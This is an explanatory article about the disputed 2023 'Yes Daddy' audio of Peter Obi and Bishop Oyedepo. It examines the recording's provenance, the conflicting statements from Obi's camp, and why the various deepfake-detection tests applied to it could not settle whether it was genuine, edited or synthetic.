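# The Peter Obi "Yes Daddy" recording and the dispute over whether it was a deepfake

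## The recording, its publication and its spread

The "Yes Daddy" recording is an audio file, 4 minutes and 17 seconds long, of what sounds like a phone call. One voice resembles that of Peter Obi, the Labour Party's candidate in Nigeria's February 2023 presidential election, and the other that of David Oyedepo, a bishop who leads one of the country's largest churches. The first man asks the second to help him win Christian votes and calls the election "a religious war". The Nigerian news site Peoples Gazette published the conversation on 1 April 2023, five weeks after the vote, in *Peter Obi, in last-minute push for votes, begs Bishop Oyedepo to help*. Obi's campaign called the file a deepfake, and Obi called it fake. Newstrends reported in *Obi finally agrees to phone conversation with Bishop Oyedepo* that he later acknowledged a private call to the bishop but denied using the phrase "a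 religious war".

### The election

Nigerians voted on 25 February 2023 for a successor to Muhammadu Buhari, a northern Muslim whose party, the All Progressives Congress (APC), had governed since 2015. Three candidates had a real chance. Bola Tinubu ran for the APC, and Atiku Abubakar, a former vice-president, ran for the People's Democratic Party (PDP). Obi, a former governor of Anambra State in the south-east, had left the PDP in May 2022 when he saw that he would not get its nomination, and joined Labour, a small party that had only ever produced one governor. The electoral commission declared Tinubu the winner and put Obi third. Obi rejected the result and filed a petition arguing that he had won. The petition was still open when the recording came out.

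Religion had shaped the race since July 2022, when Tinubu, a Muslim from the south, chose Kashim Shettima, a Muslim from the north, as his running mate. Parties customarily pair a Muslim with a Christian, and Nigerians called Tinubu's choice the Muslim-Muslim ticket. *A Religious War*, a commentary on the recording from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributes the choice to electoral need, since Tinubu would have lost the Muslim north to Atiku without a northern Muslim on the ticket. The choice had a precedent in Moshood Abiola, who won the 1993 election, later annulled, with a Muslim running mate. Many Christians still saw the ticket as a provocation, especially after years of Islamist insurgent attacks on Christian villages and churches. Obi, a Catholic with a Muslim running mate, gained from their anger. He publicly rejected any religious appeal, and as late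 as 26 March he asked Nigerians not to ascribe "ethnic or religious colouration" to his supporters, who call themselves Obidients.

Oyedepo founded the Living Faith Church, a Pentecostal church better known as Winners' Chapel, and runs it from Ota in the south-west. Pentecostalism is a Protestant movement whose pastors have large followings and political influence in Nigeria. Oyedepo is Yoruba, like Tinubu, and comes from Kwara State. A candidate from the Igbo south-east had an obvious reason to call him if he wanted Yoruba Christians to vote by faith rather than origin.

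Pentecostal congregations treat their pastors as fathers whose word is close to law, so "Daddy" is not a strange thing to call a pastor. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary reads Obi's use of the word as a Catholic politician's submission to that custom. The word also made Obi sound meek. Daily Trust's *Obi's aide* describes him as saying "Yes Daddy" repeatedly during the call, and the recording took its popular name from the phrase.

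### Genuine, edited or synthetic

A deepfake is sound or video made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech from a model that uses samples of a person's voice to imitate them. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported in April 2023 that a convincing clone could take weeks and usually needed many recordings of the target, though newer tools were shortening the work. PRNigeria's *Is Leaked Phone Conversation Between Peter Obi and Bishop Oyedepo* (2023), a fact-check from the day after the recording was published, mentioned software that could mimic a voice from a few seconds of audio. Samples of both men's voices were readily available because both speak in public for a living.

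An edited recording is a real recording that someone has cut, joined or reordered, with or without AI. The people in this dispute mostly used the word "doctored" for this. Ordinary audio software is enough to make one. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for investigative journalists, counts crude splicing among the "cheapfakes" that election propagandists were already using widely.

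That leaves three possibilities. The recording may be genuine, with both men speaking these words in this order. Someone may have edited a real call in a way that changed the meaning of what they said. Or a machine may have generated the voices, and the conversation never took place. A forger could also combine editing and voice cloning by splicing one cloned sentence into a real call, and most of the damage from this recording comes from a single sentence. Obi called the recording "fake", which could describe any of these cases except a genuine recording. That is one reason the argument over it became so confused.

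### What the voices say

The recording begins before the bishop picks up. The bishop asks whether the caller is in Lagos or Abuja, and the caller says he is in Onitsha, a city in Anambra. Asked about his chances, the caller says that the East and the Middle Belt, the religiously mixed centre of the country, are fine, but the central states of Kogi, Kwara and Niger are "worrisome", according to News Central TV's *Yoruba Monarch, Olofa Distances Self from Obi's Leaked Audio*.

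He also mentions a visit to the Olofa of Offa, the Muslim traditional ruler of a town in Kwara near the bishop's birthplace. Legit.ng reported in *Monarch Mentioned In Peter Obi's Conversation With Oyedepo Finally Opens Up* that the Olofa issued a statement on the Monday after publication. He denounced the recording as disinformation and denied any tie to Obi, but said that the palace had welcomed the candidate as any palace would. The visit therefore seems to have happened.

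SaharaReporters, another Nigerian news site, transcribed the central exchange. The bishop prays for a bright tomorrow. The caller thanks him and says that if this works "you people will never regret the support". He then asks the bishop to speak to the Christians of the South-West and Kwara, and the bishop says "Okay". The caller adds, "This is a religious war." The bishop agrees at once and turns to his own message, "Nigeria Going Forward", whose second part he means to release that day. PRNigeria places the remark about the release at 1 minute 16 seconds, so the disputed "religious war" sentence comes a little over a minute into the call. PRNigeria also reports that the bishop chose the timing so that opponents would have no time for damage control.

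The printed versions differ in wording and, more importantly, in the order of the lines. Peoples Gazette has the bishop say "I believe that" three times, where SaharaReporters has "I believe you, I believe that". The Gazette put the promise about never regretting the support after the "religious war" line. Several outlets then ran the request, the war line and the promise as one unbroken quotation, including in TheCable's *Obi's aide* and Akintaro's (2023) *NCC denies involvement in Peter Obi's leaked telephone conversation with Bishop Oyedepo*. In SaharaReporters' longer transcription, the promise comes before the war line, and the bishop speaks between the caller's lines. Anyone who read only the unbroken quotation would have taken the promise as a reward for joining the war, which the longer transcription does not support.

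The Gazette was also careless in attributing two quotes, that Nigeria needs a healthy leader and that nobody with unexplained wealth should govern. Its story presents them as the bishop's digs at Obi's rivals, then attributes them to Obi.

### Publication

The story went online on a Saturday evening, and the audio followed as an MP4 file. The Gazette justified publication by citing the gap between the call and Obi's public position on religion. The Foundation for Investigative Journalism (FIJ), a separate Nigerian newsroom, is often mentioned in connection with the recording but did not leak it. National Daily's *Obi, Oyedepo trending audio*, a reprint of FIJ's text, shows that FIJ took the file after the Gazette had published it and ran it through a detector, software that estimates whether AI made or altered a file. FIJ reported no sign of AI and published the result the same day.

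By its own account, the Gazette spent two days seeking comment from Obi and Oyedepo. It called and messaged Obi on two lines. It also sent the full audio to three of his aides and allies, Akin Osuntokun, Valentine Obienyem and Mike Ifedi, who all declined to comment. Ifedi said he was trying to talk to Obi about a measured response, which did not arrive in time. Oyedepo asked for the enquiry by WhatsApp and received it with the audio file, but gave no comment for more than a day.

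On 1 April, Peoples Gazette had reported only that Ifedi was trying to reach Obi. Four days later, Peoples Gazette (2023) wrote that the aides had failed to comment after discussing the audio with him. In both versions, Obi's aides had the file before the public did and did not call it fake when the Gazette asked. This casts some doubt on the later denials, but it is weak evidence, because aides waiting for instructions would have kept quiet whether the call was real, edited or invented.

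On 4 April the site suspended Ayoola Babalola, the reporter who wrote the story, for a month without pay. According to the staff memo, which Peoples Gazette (2023) published, he was suspended because he had answered online abuse with scathing posts, some of them months old, and had broken the newsroom's social media policy. He deleted the posts and agreed to counselling. Some Twitter users took the suspension as a retraction, but the memo called the story a scoop. Ripples Nigeria's *Did a media house suspend its reporter for publishing leaked call* rated the claim that he lost his pay for publishing the call as misleading.

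### Where the file came from

The Gazette has never named its source. On 5 April, after Obi threatened to sue, its deputy managing editor, Boladale Adekoya, said that the newsroom had "properly sourced and authenticated" the audio and would protect the source "to any length". He did not say how the newsroom had authenticated it. He also suggested that Obi wanted a trial to force the source into the open.

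The dispute never went to trial, so no court examined where the file came from. In September 2025 Peoples Gazette (2025) quoted Tanko Yunusa, the coordinator of Obi's movement, as saying that Obi had "reserved his legal options" and that staying out of court was a strategy, not an admission of guilt. When Obi began a second presidential campaign in August 2026, Peoples Gazette's *I won't focus on religion, ethnicity in my 2027 presidential election campaign* (2026) repeated the original account and added nothing about the recording's source.

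The best-known theory about the leak came from Obi's media aide, Obienyem. On Sunday 2 April he wrote on Facebook that a committee was going through every call Obi had made in the past three years, looking for any mention of an "interim government" or anything else that would let them prosecute Obi for treason. He wrote that "our prodigal brother from Nnewi", a town in Anambra, led the committee. He didn't name the man, but TheCable wrote that people understood him to mean a prominent APC member living in Lagos.

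Newspapers differ on who sat on the committee. Daily Trust and TheCable quote Obienyem as writing "some Communications experts". SaharaReporters and *Confusion In Obi's Camp Over Leaked Election Phone Call* (Isuwa, 2023) quote a version that mentions people from the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), the telecoms regulator. Peoples Gazette's *Peter Obi's spokesman blames NCC for leaked call with Oyedepo* (2023) names the regulator in its headline but has "Communications experts" in the quotation below it. Obienyem may have changed the post or sent out two versions.

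In both versions the allegation begins with the words "I heard", and Obienyem offered no document, witness or name to support it. The allegation also implies, perhaps without his intending it, that the call took place, because a committee that listens in on calls can only leak a real one. If he is right, the recording could have been edited, but the conversation could not have been entirely generated by a machine.

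The NCC denied the allegations on 4 April and said it had reported them to the security agencies. Its statement, quoted by Akintaro, said that under the Nigerian Communications Act of 2003 it "does not and cannot" track or leak anyone's calls. This denial rests on what the law permits the NCC to do, and it covers only the NCC. PRNigeria raised the possibility that hackers or an intelligence service had intercepted the call.

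The ICIR's *Obi's camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* noted that some Twitter users found it suspicious that the recording starts before the bishop answers. If the call was real, this makes it more likely that it was recorded at the caller's end of the line, or in the network in between, than on the bishop's phone. Who recorded the call, if there was one, remains unknown.

### How it spread

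By noon on Sunday 2 April, less than a day after publication, PRNigeria counted 6.9 million views on the Gazette's Twitter account, with 2,768 retweets and 4,103 quote posts. More people shared the recording with a comment than without one. BusinessDay reported more than 10.3 million views as of 10 April. If both outlets were counting the same post, about two-thirds of those views came in the first day. Twitter counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures give little indication of how many people played the recording, and even less of how many listened past the first minute.

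The hashtag #YesDaddy trended within days. 21st Century Chronicle found that Obi's opponents were using it to mock his supporters, who were using it to back him. Festus Keyamo, the spokesman for Tinubu's campaign, had already written about the "Yes-Daddy" audio on the Sunday and declared that Obi's hope of ever becoming president was dead.

The recording's spread could not have changed the election result, because Nigerians had voted 35 days before anyone outside the Gazette's circle is known to have heard the file. But it could still affect Obi's standing while he fought his petition, and his prospects at a later election, above all in the Muslim north. Shehu Sadiq, a Twitter user quoted by 21st Century Chronicle, wrote that northerners who had voted for Obi would do so again in a rerun. Another, posting as Sarki, wrote that someone had translated the conversation into Hausa, the main language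 of the north, and that the APC was sending it to WhatsApp contacts and groups.

Sarki's post is weak evidence for either the translation or the party's part in it, but a Hausa version would have let northerners who did not follow the English understand Obi's alleged words. A columnist in Peoples Gazette, who was convinced the recording was genuine, observed that southern Christian politicians discuss their religious strategy in English, which most Nigerians can follow, while northern Muslim politicians do so in Hausa, which few southerners understand.

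## How Obi's side explained the recording

Obi made no public comment on the recording for four days. In that time, the people who spoke for him variously described it as a genuine call, an edited call and a deepfake. Nearly all of these accounts came on Sunday 2 April. The table lists them in rough order, with the possibility each one implies.

| Date (2023) | Speaker | Account | Possibility implied |
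|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April, about 1 a.m. | Kenneth Okonkwo, campaign spokesman | A private conversation that opponents misread | Genuine |
| 2 April | Valentine Obienyem, Obi's media aide | A real call, "badly doctored" to remove its context | Edited |
| About 2 April | Ndi Kato, campaign spokeswoman | "Doctored" | Edited |
| 2 April | Diran Onifade and Yunusa Tanko, for the campaign | A "deep fake audio file" | Synthetic |
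| 5 April | Obi | "Fake" and "fake doctored" | Anything except genuine |
| 1 May | Obi | A real call in which he never said "religious war" | Edited, or partly synthetic |

### The first weekend

Okonkwo answered first, in a Twitter thread. According to TheCable's *‘Yes Daddy’ — Kenneth Okonkwo says leaked audio of Obi, Oyedepo is authentic*, he called the file an "audio tape of private conversation" and accused "political criminals" of twisting it. His tweet is dated 1 April, but other reports place it on Sunday. The ID number in The Guardian Nigeria's link to the tweet gives a posting time just before midnight GMT, which was nearly 1 a.m. on Sunday in Nigeria. News Central's *Nigeria’s Labour Party in Disarray Over Alleged Leaked Phone Conversation* puts the thread a few hours after Onifade's statement. That order is doubtful because Onifade would have had to issue his Sunday statement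 on Saturday evening.

Okonkwo appealed to context, quoting the bishop as saying that all Nigerians have an equal stake in the nation, and said Obi only wanted help spreading that message. He argued that the APC was waging the religious war, because it had filled its presidential ticket, its chairmanship and the top posts in parliament from one religion, while Obi had a Muslim running mate. The recorded sentence could mean this, but nothing in it suggests this reading. The caller doesn't say who is waging the war, and he has just asked the bishop to speak to Christians.

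Okonkwo had strong reason to deny the recording, so his acceptance of it is some evidence that it was real. He also stood by it when Obi's supporters abused him, replying that "Honesty is the best policy", Peoples Gazette reported. But he did not claim to have heard the call live or to have asked Obi about it. He posted within hours of the recording's publication and may have recognised the voice and assumed that the file was real.

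According to Isuwa, Obienyem posted on Facebook later that Sunday under the title "Obi versus Oyedepo: Too bad". Besides giving his theory about who leaked the call, he wrote that the leakers had cut out a discussion of the Muslim-Muslim ticket. By his account, Obi had said in that passage that a society like Nigeria's needed religious balance, and that "their recklessness had made Christians to assume it was a religious war".

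If Obi's original words were something like "they have made Christians assume this is a religious war", an editor could have produced "this is a religious war" by deleting the first half, without any voice cloning. The bishop would then have been agreeing with a complaint about the APC. Such an edit would leave a join directly before "this". But if the editor removed only an earlier passage about the ticket, then Obi did say "This is a religious war", and the missing context would soften the sentence without making it false.

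Obienyem released no fuller recording and did not explain how he knew what the leakers had cut. He may have learned it from Obi. The columnist Farooq Kperogi, writing in Peoples Gazette, called the post the most persuasive admission yet that the tape was real. Obienyem did admit that the call took place, but Kperogi also treated the post as confirmation that the recording was accurate, which Obienyem disputed.

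Kato contradicted Okonkwo on the Nigerian news channel Arise Television, calling the conversation "doctored". The Peoples Gazette opinion article *Does leaked audio portray Peter Obi as a religious bigot?* (2023) describes her as the first spokesperson to do so and complains that she offered no evidence.

Onifade, who ran the campaign's media office, and Tanko, its chief spokesperson (the Gazette gives his name as Tanko Yunusa), issued the official statement. TheCable's *LP campaign* quotes them as accusing the APC of circulating "a deep fake audio file aimed at promoting religious tension". They did not name any software, test or suspected forger, or say whether Obi had phoned the bishop. They argued instead that the APC wanted to damage a man who was challenging its victory, and that Obi had told Nigerians not to vote by religion or tribe. Arise News' *Peter Obi Debunks Yes Daddy Audio*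 reports that the party called the clip a forgery but also described it as manipulated to suit a narrative, which suggests editing.

Obi's supporters were blaming AI on Twitter before his campaign called the recording a deepfake. The ICIR found that their resistance to Okonkwo's thread prompted the campaign to disown the thread. Onifade and Tanko adopted the supporters' explanation, and nothing suggests that they had examined the file first. Akin Osuntokun, the campaign's director-general, who had received the audio before publication, told reporters that he had nothing to say.

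### What the bishop denied

Oyedepo spoke the same Sunday at a service at his church's headquarters in Ota. Channels Television's *I Have Never Campaigned For Any Politician* (2023) noted that he did not mention the recording. "Nobody had ever told me what to say in this world," he told the congregation. He said he had never campaigned for anybody or spoken on anybody's behalf, and would not do so "till I go to heaven". He also said that every party in the country had come to him for prayers and advice, and that some had taken the advice and seen results.

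Oyedepo therefore denied taking instructions on what to say, campaigning, and speaking for someone else. He did not deny that Obi had called him, that Obi had asked for help with Christian voters, or that the voice in the recording was his own. Ezeja, in *Obi Purported Leaked Audio*, pointed out that the bishop never said whether he had spoken with Obi. Some coverage went beyond his words. The ICIR put his remarks under a heading about denying involvement, and Kperogi wrote that Oyedepo had named Obi among the politicians who call him, although he named nobody in the quoted remarks.

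The bishop's denials could all be true even if the recording is genuine. In the recording, the caller makes a request rather than telling the bishop what to preach, and the bishop has already prepared the message he means to release. He could have said "Okay" on the phone and then done nothing for Obi, or released his message and regarded it as his own. The remark about every party seeking his advice makes some contact with Labour likely, but it does not establish that this particular call took place.

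### "Fake" and "doctored"

Obi addressed the recording in a series of tweets on Wednesday 5 April. Channels Television's *'I Never Said 2023 Election Is Religious War', Obi Disowns Viral Audio* (2023) reports that he listed "a fake doctored audio call" and pressure on him to leave the country among what he described as the government's attempts to distract people from a stolen election. He called the audio "fake" and said that at no time did he "ever say, think, or even imply" that the election was a religious war. He also said that he had instructed his lawyers to act against Peoples Gazette and others.

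Obi denied the words in the broadest possible terms, which contradicts Okonkwo, who had accepted the words and argued about their meaning. The denial does not strictly contradict Obienyem, because reporting that Christians have come to assume a religious war is not the same as calling the election one. Obi did not say whether he had phoned Oyedepo. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary pointed out at the time that neither man had denied having a conversation.

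Lai Mohammed, the Minister of Information and Culture, attacked the phrase "fake doctored" at a press briefing in London soon afterwards, on a Monday (probably 10 April). "If it is fake, it means it never took place," he said, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *FG challenges Obi to provide clarification on leaked audio conversation*. If it was doctored, he argued, a conversation had taken place and someone had manipulated it. He challenged Obi to say which it was and, if the recording was doctored, which part: the beginning, the middle, the end, the "Yes Daddy" or the mention of a religious war.

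Mohammed was a partisan critic who served in the APC government, had recently used a press conference in Washington to accuse Obi of treasonable rhetoric, and had come to London to defend the legitimacy of the election. In the same briefing, he used the recording as proof that Obi had campaigned on religion and ethnicity, which assumes that the recording was genuine.

Obi's phrase is vague, but it is not a contradiction. Mohammed's argument works only if "fake" means that no conversation took place. People also call a real thing fake when someone has falsified it, such as a cheque with an altered amount, and in that sense every doctored recording is fake. Even in Mohammed's strict sense, a recording could be both doctored and fake, because a forger could splice speeches and unrelated calls into a conversation that never happened.

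Mohammed's follow-up question was harder to answer. Unlike any audio analyst, Obi knew whether he had made the call and, if so, roughly what he had said, so he could have named the false lines on the first day. There was also a more serious contradiction than the one between the two adjectives. Okonkwo and Obienyem said there had been a call, while the campaign's official statement gave the public no reason to think so.

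### The Arise interview

Obi gave part of his side's explanation on Arise Television on the evening of Monday 1 May 2023, a date that Legit.ng's *Why I Was Delayed by UK Immigration Officers* confirms. According to Tribune Online's *‘Yes Daddy’: Peter Obi admits phoning Bishop Oyedepo*, he was asked whether the "Yes Daddy" call had taken place. "There was a conversation," he said. "But I never said it was a religious war." He said he had been "begging the bishop to help me ask his people to vote", as he had begged for votes for six months. He defended himself against the charge of bigotry by pointing to the mosques he had built as governor, the number of Muslims he had sent to Mecca, and his closeness to his Muslim running mate, Datti Baba-Ahmed.

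This confirms that the two men spoke and that the main purpose of the call in the recording was to get the bishop to bring his followers to the polls. In the answers quoted by Tribune Online and by TheCable's *‘Yes daddy’: I phoned Oyedepo but never called election religious war*, Obi did not dispute the words "Yes Daddy" or the remarks about Kwara and the other worrying states. He didn't call the recording a deepfake either, and said, "Call it whatever you want to call it."

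The dispute had narrowed to one sentence, "This is a religious war", and the bishop's reply to it. Obi may have said it and later denied or forgotten it. Someone may have cut a longer remark down to those words, or inserted them with a cloned voice. The interview does not strictly rule out a fully synthetic recording, because a forger who knew about the real call could have imitated all of it. But that forger would have had to learn what the men discussed and recreate the whole conversation, even though the only damaging addition was a few words long.

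Obi's interview is hard to reconcile with Obienyem's account. Obi asked, "Do you think I can just pick a phone and say 'religious war'?", which most naturally means that the phrase never came up. Obienyem said Obi did use it, but only to describe what others had led Christians to believe. The two accounts are compatible if Obi meant only that he had never endorsed the phrase. But then he could have made a stronger defence by telling viewers that he had been criticising the Muslim-Muslim ticket and that his opponents had cut the criticism out. He doesn't mention a missing passage in either report of the interview. Either Obienyem guessed what was said on the call, or Obi chose a simpler denial than the facts allowed.

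### Voice cloning in early 2023

Obi's supporters on Twitter blamed two products by name, ElevenLabs and Microsoft's VALL-E. Only one of them was available to a forger.

In January 2023 ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened its speech generator to the public. A user could upload about a minute of someone's voice, type a text and hear it read in an imitation of that voice. Within days people were posting fake clips of celebrities, and the company responded by restricting cloning to paying customers, at a few dollars a month. By February, anyone with a payment card and some of Obi's interviews could have tried to clone his voice. Microsoft's researchers also announced VALL-E in January, and reported that it could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. They published demonstration clips but did not release the model, so nobody outside the company could have used Microsoft's version to make this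 recording. They also acknowledged that it worked less well for speakers with accents, and that its training data consisted mostly of people reading audiobooks.

Those weaknesses matter for a call between two Nigerians, because speech generators of the time worked best with a single person reading prepared text in a familiar American or British accent. In the recording, two men greet each other, interrupt and murmur agreement for more than four minutes. To fake the whole call with these generators, a forger would have had to clone both voices with their accents intact, generate each line until it sounded unrehearsed, and then place the lines by hand so that the replies overlapped naturally. The forger could instead have used open-source voice conversion, which turns one person's speech into another's voice. Two Nigerian actors could have performed the call and kept the accent and timing,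 but the forger would have needed to train the software on recordings of each man. Telephone sound would have helped the forger in either case, because a phone line removes much of the detail in which a clone's flaws are audible.

Cloning the voices was possible in the five weeks between the election and the recording's publication. BusinessDay cited Resemble AI, another commercial cloning tool, as one that did not need vast amounts of data. In the same article, BusinessDay conceded that there was no concrete evidence the recording was fake and that the voices could easily pass for those of Obi and Oyedepo.

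A forger would also have needed a convincing script. Some Twitter users thought the script contained a mistake, because the caller says he will vote in Onitsha and Obi comes from Agulu, another town in Anambra. The ICIR found that Obi had been in Onitsha two days before the election (which it misdated to 25 March). This answers the objection but does little to authenticate the recording, since a forger could have followed Obi's movements in the news. The recording's release after the election is also slight evidence against forgery, since a fake meant to take votes from Obi would have been most useful before it.

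It is much easier to believe that someone inserted a single cloned sentence into a real call. The forger would have needed to clone only one voice, and could have generated dozens of attempts and kept the best. The forger would still have had to match the line noise and rhythm of the rest of the call. This is the only version of the deepfake claim that fits comfortably with what Obi said in May, but neither he nor his campaign ever put it forward.

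### The lawsuit

Several outlets reported Obi's threat of legal action as if he had already sued. Blueprint's headline was *Peter Obi drags People's Gazette to court over 'fake audio leak'*, but the article reported only the tweets. BusinessDay wrote that the Gazette "faces a lawsuit".

Kperogi predicted that April that the threat would "peter out quietly". Truth is a defence to libel, he argued, so the Gazette would ask the court to have experts authenticate the file, and Obi would lose. Obi could instead have sued for invasion of privacy, under the section of Nigeria's constitution that protects telephone conversations, but he would have had to accept that the conversation was his. Kperogi's forecast relies on his certainty that the recording was genuine, but the dilemma he described does not depend on it. After the May interview, a privacy claim would have required Obi to concede less,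 because he had already admitted the call, while a libel claim would have depended on whether he had spoken one particular sentence.

Obi sued on neither ground. When Tanko defended that choice as a strategy on 1 September 2025, Peoples Gazette reported in its headline that Obi "had no plan to sue". Tanko's quoted statement was weaker. He said Obi had chosen not to "waste years in court". Neither the Gazette nor News Express' *Obi does not engage in, endorse personal attacks* quotes Tanko as saying that the threat was empty from the start. His quoted remarks on the recording also don't repeat the deepfake claim that he and Onifade signed in 2023.

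His reason, that a case would take years, is realistic, but it has not stopped Obi from suing over other matters. On 3 October 2025, a month after Tanko's statement, Obi filed a defamation suit against the activist and lawyer Deji Adeyanju over social media posts, demanding 1.5 billion naira, TheNigeriaLawyer reported. In June 2026 he filed another against Okonkwo, for 5 billion naira, according to Abdulrahman's *Obi Files N5bn Defamation Suit Against Ex-Ally Okonkwo*. Okonkwo was the former spokesman who had been the first on Obi's side to accept the recording as real.

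## The tests of the recording and what they could show

At least five people or newsrooms tested the recording and reached opposite conclusions. Most used tools that could not show whether it was a deepfake. None is known to have had the original file, and the published copy had lost some of the evidence that an examiner would look for.

### The Deepware scanner

FIJ and PRNigeria both relied on Deepware, an online deepfake scanner. According to FIJ's text, reprinted by National Daily, Deepware showed that the audio "was not AI-generated" and had not been technologically altered. PRNigeria ran the scanner a day later and reported the same result.

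Deepware's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the company's scanner looks for altered or swapped faces in video, and adds, "We do not detect whether the voice is manipulated". The scanner takes about one frame per second, groups the faces that appear consistently and scores only those. A video with no faces gets the result "NO DEEPFAKE DETECTED(50%)".

The Gazette had released the recording as an MP4, a format that normally holds video, which would explain why the scanner accepted it. FIJ and PRNigeria probably got the default message and treated it as a finding, although neither published the score it received. If the video showed a photograph of the two men, the scanner would have scored the photograph.

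The company's FAQ is undated, so Deepware could have added voice detection by April 2023 without updating the page. That is unlikely, because the company wrote there that it was still working on voice detection. FIJ had some excuse for the mistake, since it quoted Deepware publicity that promised to detect fake "visual and audio communication". It also cited a newspaper that had used Deepware to expose a recording of Atiku as a deepfake, but that was a sound recording too. The ICIR was more careful and wrote that the software's effectiveness was "still under question".

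FIJ also said it had analysed the voices and found "unique characteristics that are almost impossible to replicate in deepfakes". It did not describe the characteristics or say who found them or what software they used, so nobody can repeat the analysis. Kperogi wrote in his Peoples Gazette column that he had used "multiple deepfake detection software" and found no sign of editing or AI, but he named no program and gave no scores, so his checks cannot be repeated either.

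### Matching the voices

PRNigeria also compared the two voices with public recordings of Obi and Oyedepo, using what it called "speech recognition freeware". It reported 93% "accuracy" for Obi and 84% for Oyedepo. Speech recognition turns speech into text, so PRNigeria presumably meant speaker comparison, which measures how closely a voice matches known recordings of a person. Modern programs convert each recording into a list of numbers representing the voice, then calculate how similar the two lists are.

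The 93% is a similarity score, not the probability that the speaker was Obi. Interpreting it requires knowing how two genuine recordings of Obi score against each other, and how another Igbo man of his age would score against Obi over a phone line. PRNigeria gave neither figure and did not name the program.

Even a very high similarity score cannot rule out a clone, because cloning software is built to reproduce the features that speaker comparison measures. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 40 members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and compared the clones with the real speakers. Across five text-to-speech programs, the median similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of those programs were not available in early 2023, but a forger at that time would also have been trying to match the speaker's voice.

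Speaker comparison is even less useful for detecting edits. If someone cut a real call, every remaining word is still in the speaker's own voice, so the score should barely change. A single cloned sentence in a recording of more than four minutes would also have little effect on a score calculated from the whole file.

PRNigeria then sent the audio to three "voice recognition experts", one from an intelligence service, one from a forensic agency and one a private consultant. It wrote that they "separately confirmed that the voices were factual". This could be the best evidence of the group, because a trained examiner can notice things that software misses, but PRNigeria did not name the experts or describe their methods. The finding it reported also addresses only whose voices they were. PRNigeria had suggested that an intelligence service might have intercepted the call, so the expert from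 such a service may not have been neutral.

If the experts relied mostly on listening, their agreement is even weaker evidence. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who spotted the fakes only 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Those listeners were not forensic experts, but the result is a reason to want more evidence than an expert's opinion.

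### The tests that found a fake

The Twitter account Democracy Watchman published what it called a forensic audit. BusinessDay reported that the audit began with Scene Edit Detection, a feature of the video editor Adobe Premiere Pro, which supposedly found "4 different audios that have been put together".

Scene Edit Detection looks for cuts in the picture. Adobe's *DISCUSS* (2020), the post announcing the feature, describes it as finding the cut points in a single video. Adobe's *Detect edit points using Scene Edit Detection* (2023) explains that Premiere adds a cut wherever the scene changes and automatically cuts the linked audio at the same points. If the picture in the video containing the recording changed three times, for example to show a new photograph or caption, Premiere would split a continuous phone call into four pieces. The four "audios" are therefore not evidence that anyone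 edited the sound.

Democracy Watchman's second tool, the open-source detector dessa-oss, does analyse sound. It converts a clip into a spectrogram, an image of the frequencies present at each moment, and classifies the image as real or fake. It labelled the recording AI-generated.

The detector's training makes that result hard to trust. According to Dessa's *DeepFake Audio Detection Tutorial*, Dessa trained the model on short clips from ASVspoof 2019, a research competition dataset. The fakes in that dataset came from speech generators of 2018 and earlier. Dessa calls the model a "simple baseline" and reports 85% accuracy on its test set. About 90% of the clips in the part of ASVspoof 2019 that Dessa used are fake, according to counts in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). If Dessa's test set had the same mix, labelling every clip fake would have been more accurate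 than using the model.

Other detectors trained on the same dataset often mistake real speech for fake. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, tested four of them in its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*. They correctly classified about 48% to 63% of modern clips, where guessing would score 50%, and one labelled every clip fake. Gris and colleagues found that another copy of AASIST, one of these models, flagged 90% of their genuine parliamentary recordings as fake. Neither group tested dessa-oss, but it could easily have labelled a genuine Nigerian phone call as AI-generated.

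Silas Jonathan, who heads digital investigations at the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, used a subscription service called AI Voice Detector and also concluded that the recording was a deepfake. *Tips and tools for conducting forensic audio investigations* (Chijioke, 2025) wrongly places his test "ahead of the 2023 presidential election"; the recording came out only after the vote.

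Chijioke gives no score for the test and does not say which copy Jonathan used. He quotes Jonathan as saying, "It was not Obi, it was a deepfake generated using AI." Chijioke repeated this conclusion in 2025, although Obi had admitted phoning the bishop two years earlier. Jonathan also advises journalists to listen for shaky pronunciation, unnatural pauses and sudden changes in speech, but Chijioke does not report where Jonathan heard any of these in the recording. A bad phone line or a clumsy edit can also produce some of them.

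Obi's supporters also claimed that a laboratory in Israel had disproved the recording. Daily Trust's *A nation with daddy issues* mentions the claim and calls the laboratory "imaginary". No laboratory is known to have published such a report, so the rumour is not evidence against the recording.

### How much a verdict should count

A detector that is right 70% of the time on both real and machine-made recordings would label 70 out of 100 real recordings "real", along with 30 out of 100 fakes. If the Obi recording was equally likely to be real or machine-made before any test, a "real" verdict from this detector would raise the probability that it is real from 50% to 70%.

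A scanner that ignores the sound returns "no deepfake" for all 200 files, so its result leaves the odds at 100:100. Deepware most likely worked this way. Even with a good detector, a second newsroom that runs the same tool on the same file adds no evidence, because the program will normally repeat its answer, including any mistake. PRNigeria's Deepware result therefore did not confirm FIJ's.

Two detectors that agree give stronger evidence than one if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each is right 70% of the time, and the recording was equally likely to be real or fake before the tests. If both return "real", the odds that it is real are 49:9, a probability of about 84%. If one returns "real" and the other "fake", the results cancel out. Nobody can do this calculation for the actual tests, because the people who ran them published no error rates for phone calls like this one.

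The example also leaves out the third possibility, an edited call. Suppose that genuine, edited and synthetic calls are equally likely initially, and that the editor only cut real speech. The detector should then give the same results for an edited call as for a genuine one. After a "real" verdict, the odds are 70:70:30, which makes genuine and edited 41% likely each and synthetic 18%. The verdict makes a fully synthetic recording less likely, but it doesn't help separate a genuine call from a doctored one, which is the most important distinction in this dispute.

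### What compression removes

Democracy Watchman also reported that the audio had been compressed several times to move it between platforms, and that the file no longer had its metadata, such as when and on what device it was made. Both findings are plausible, but neither is a sign of forgery, because messaging apps and social networks routinely recompress uploads and strip their metadata.

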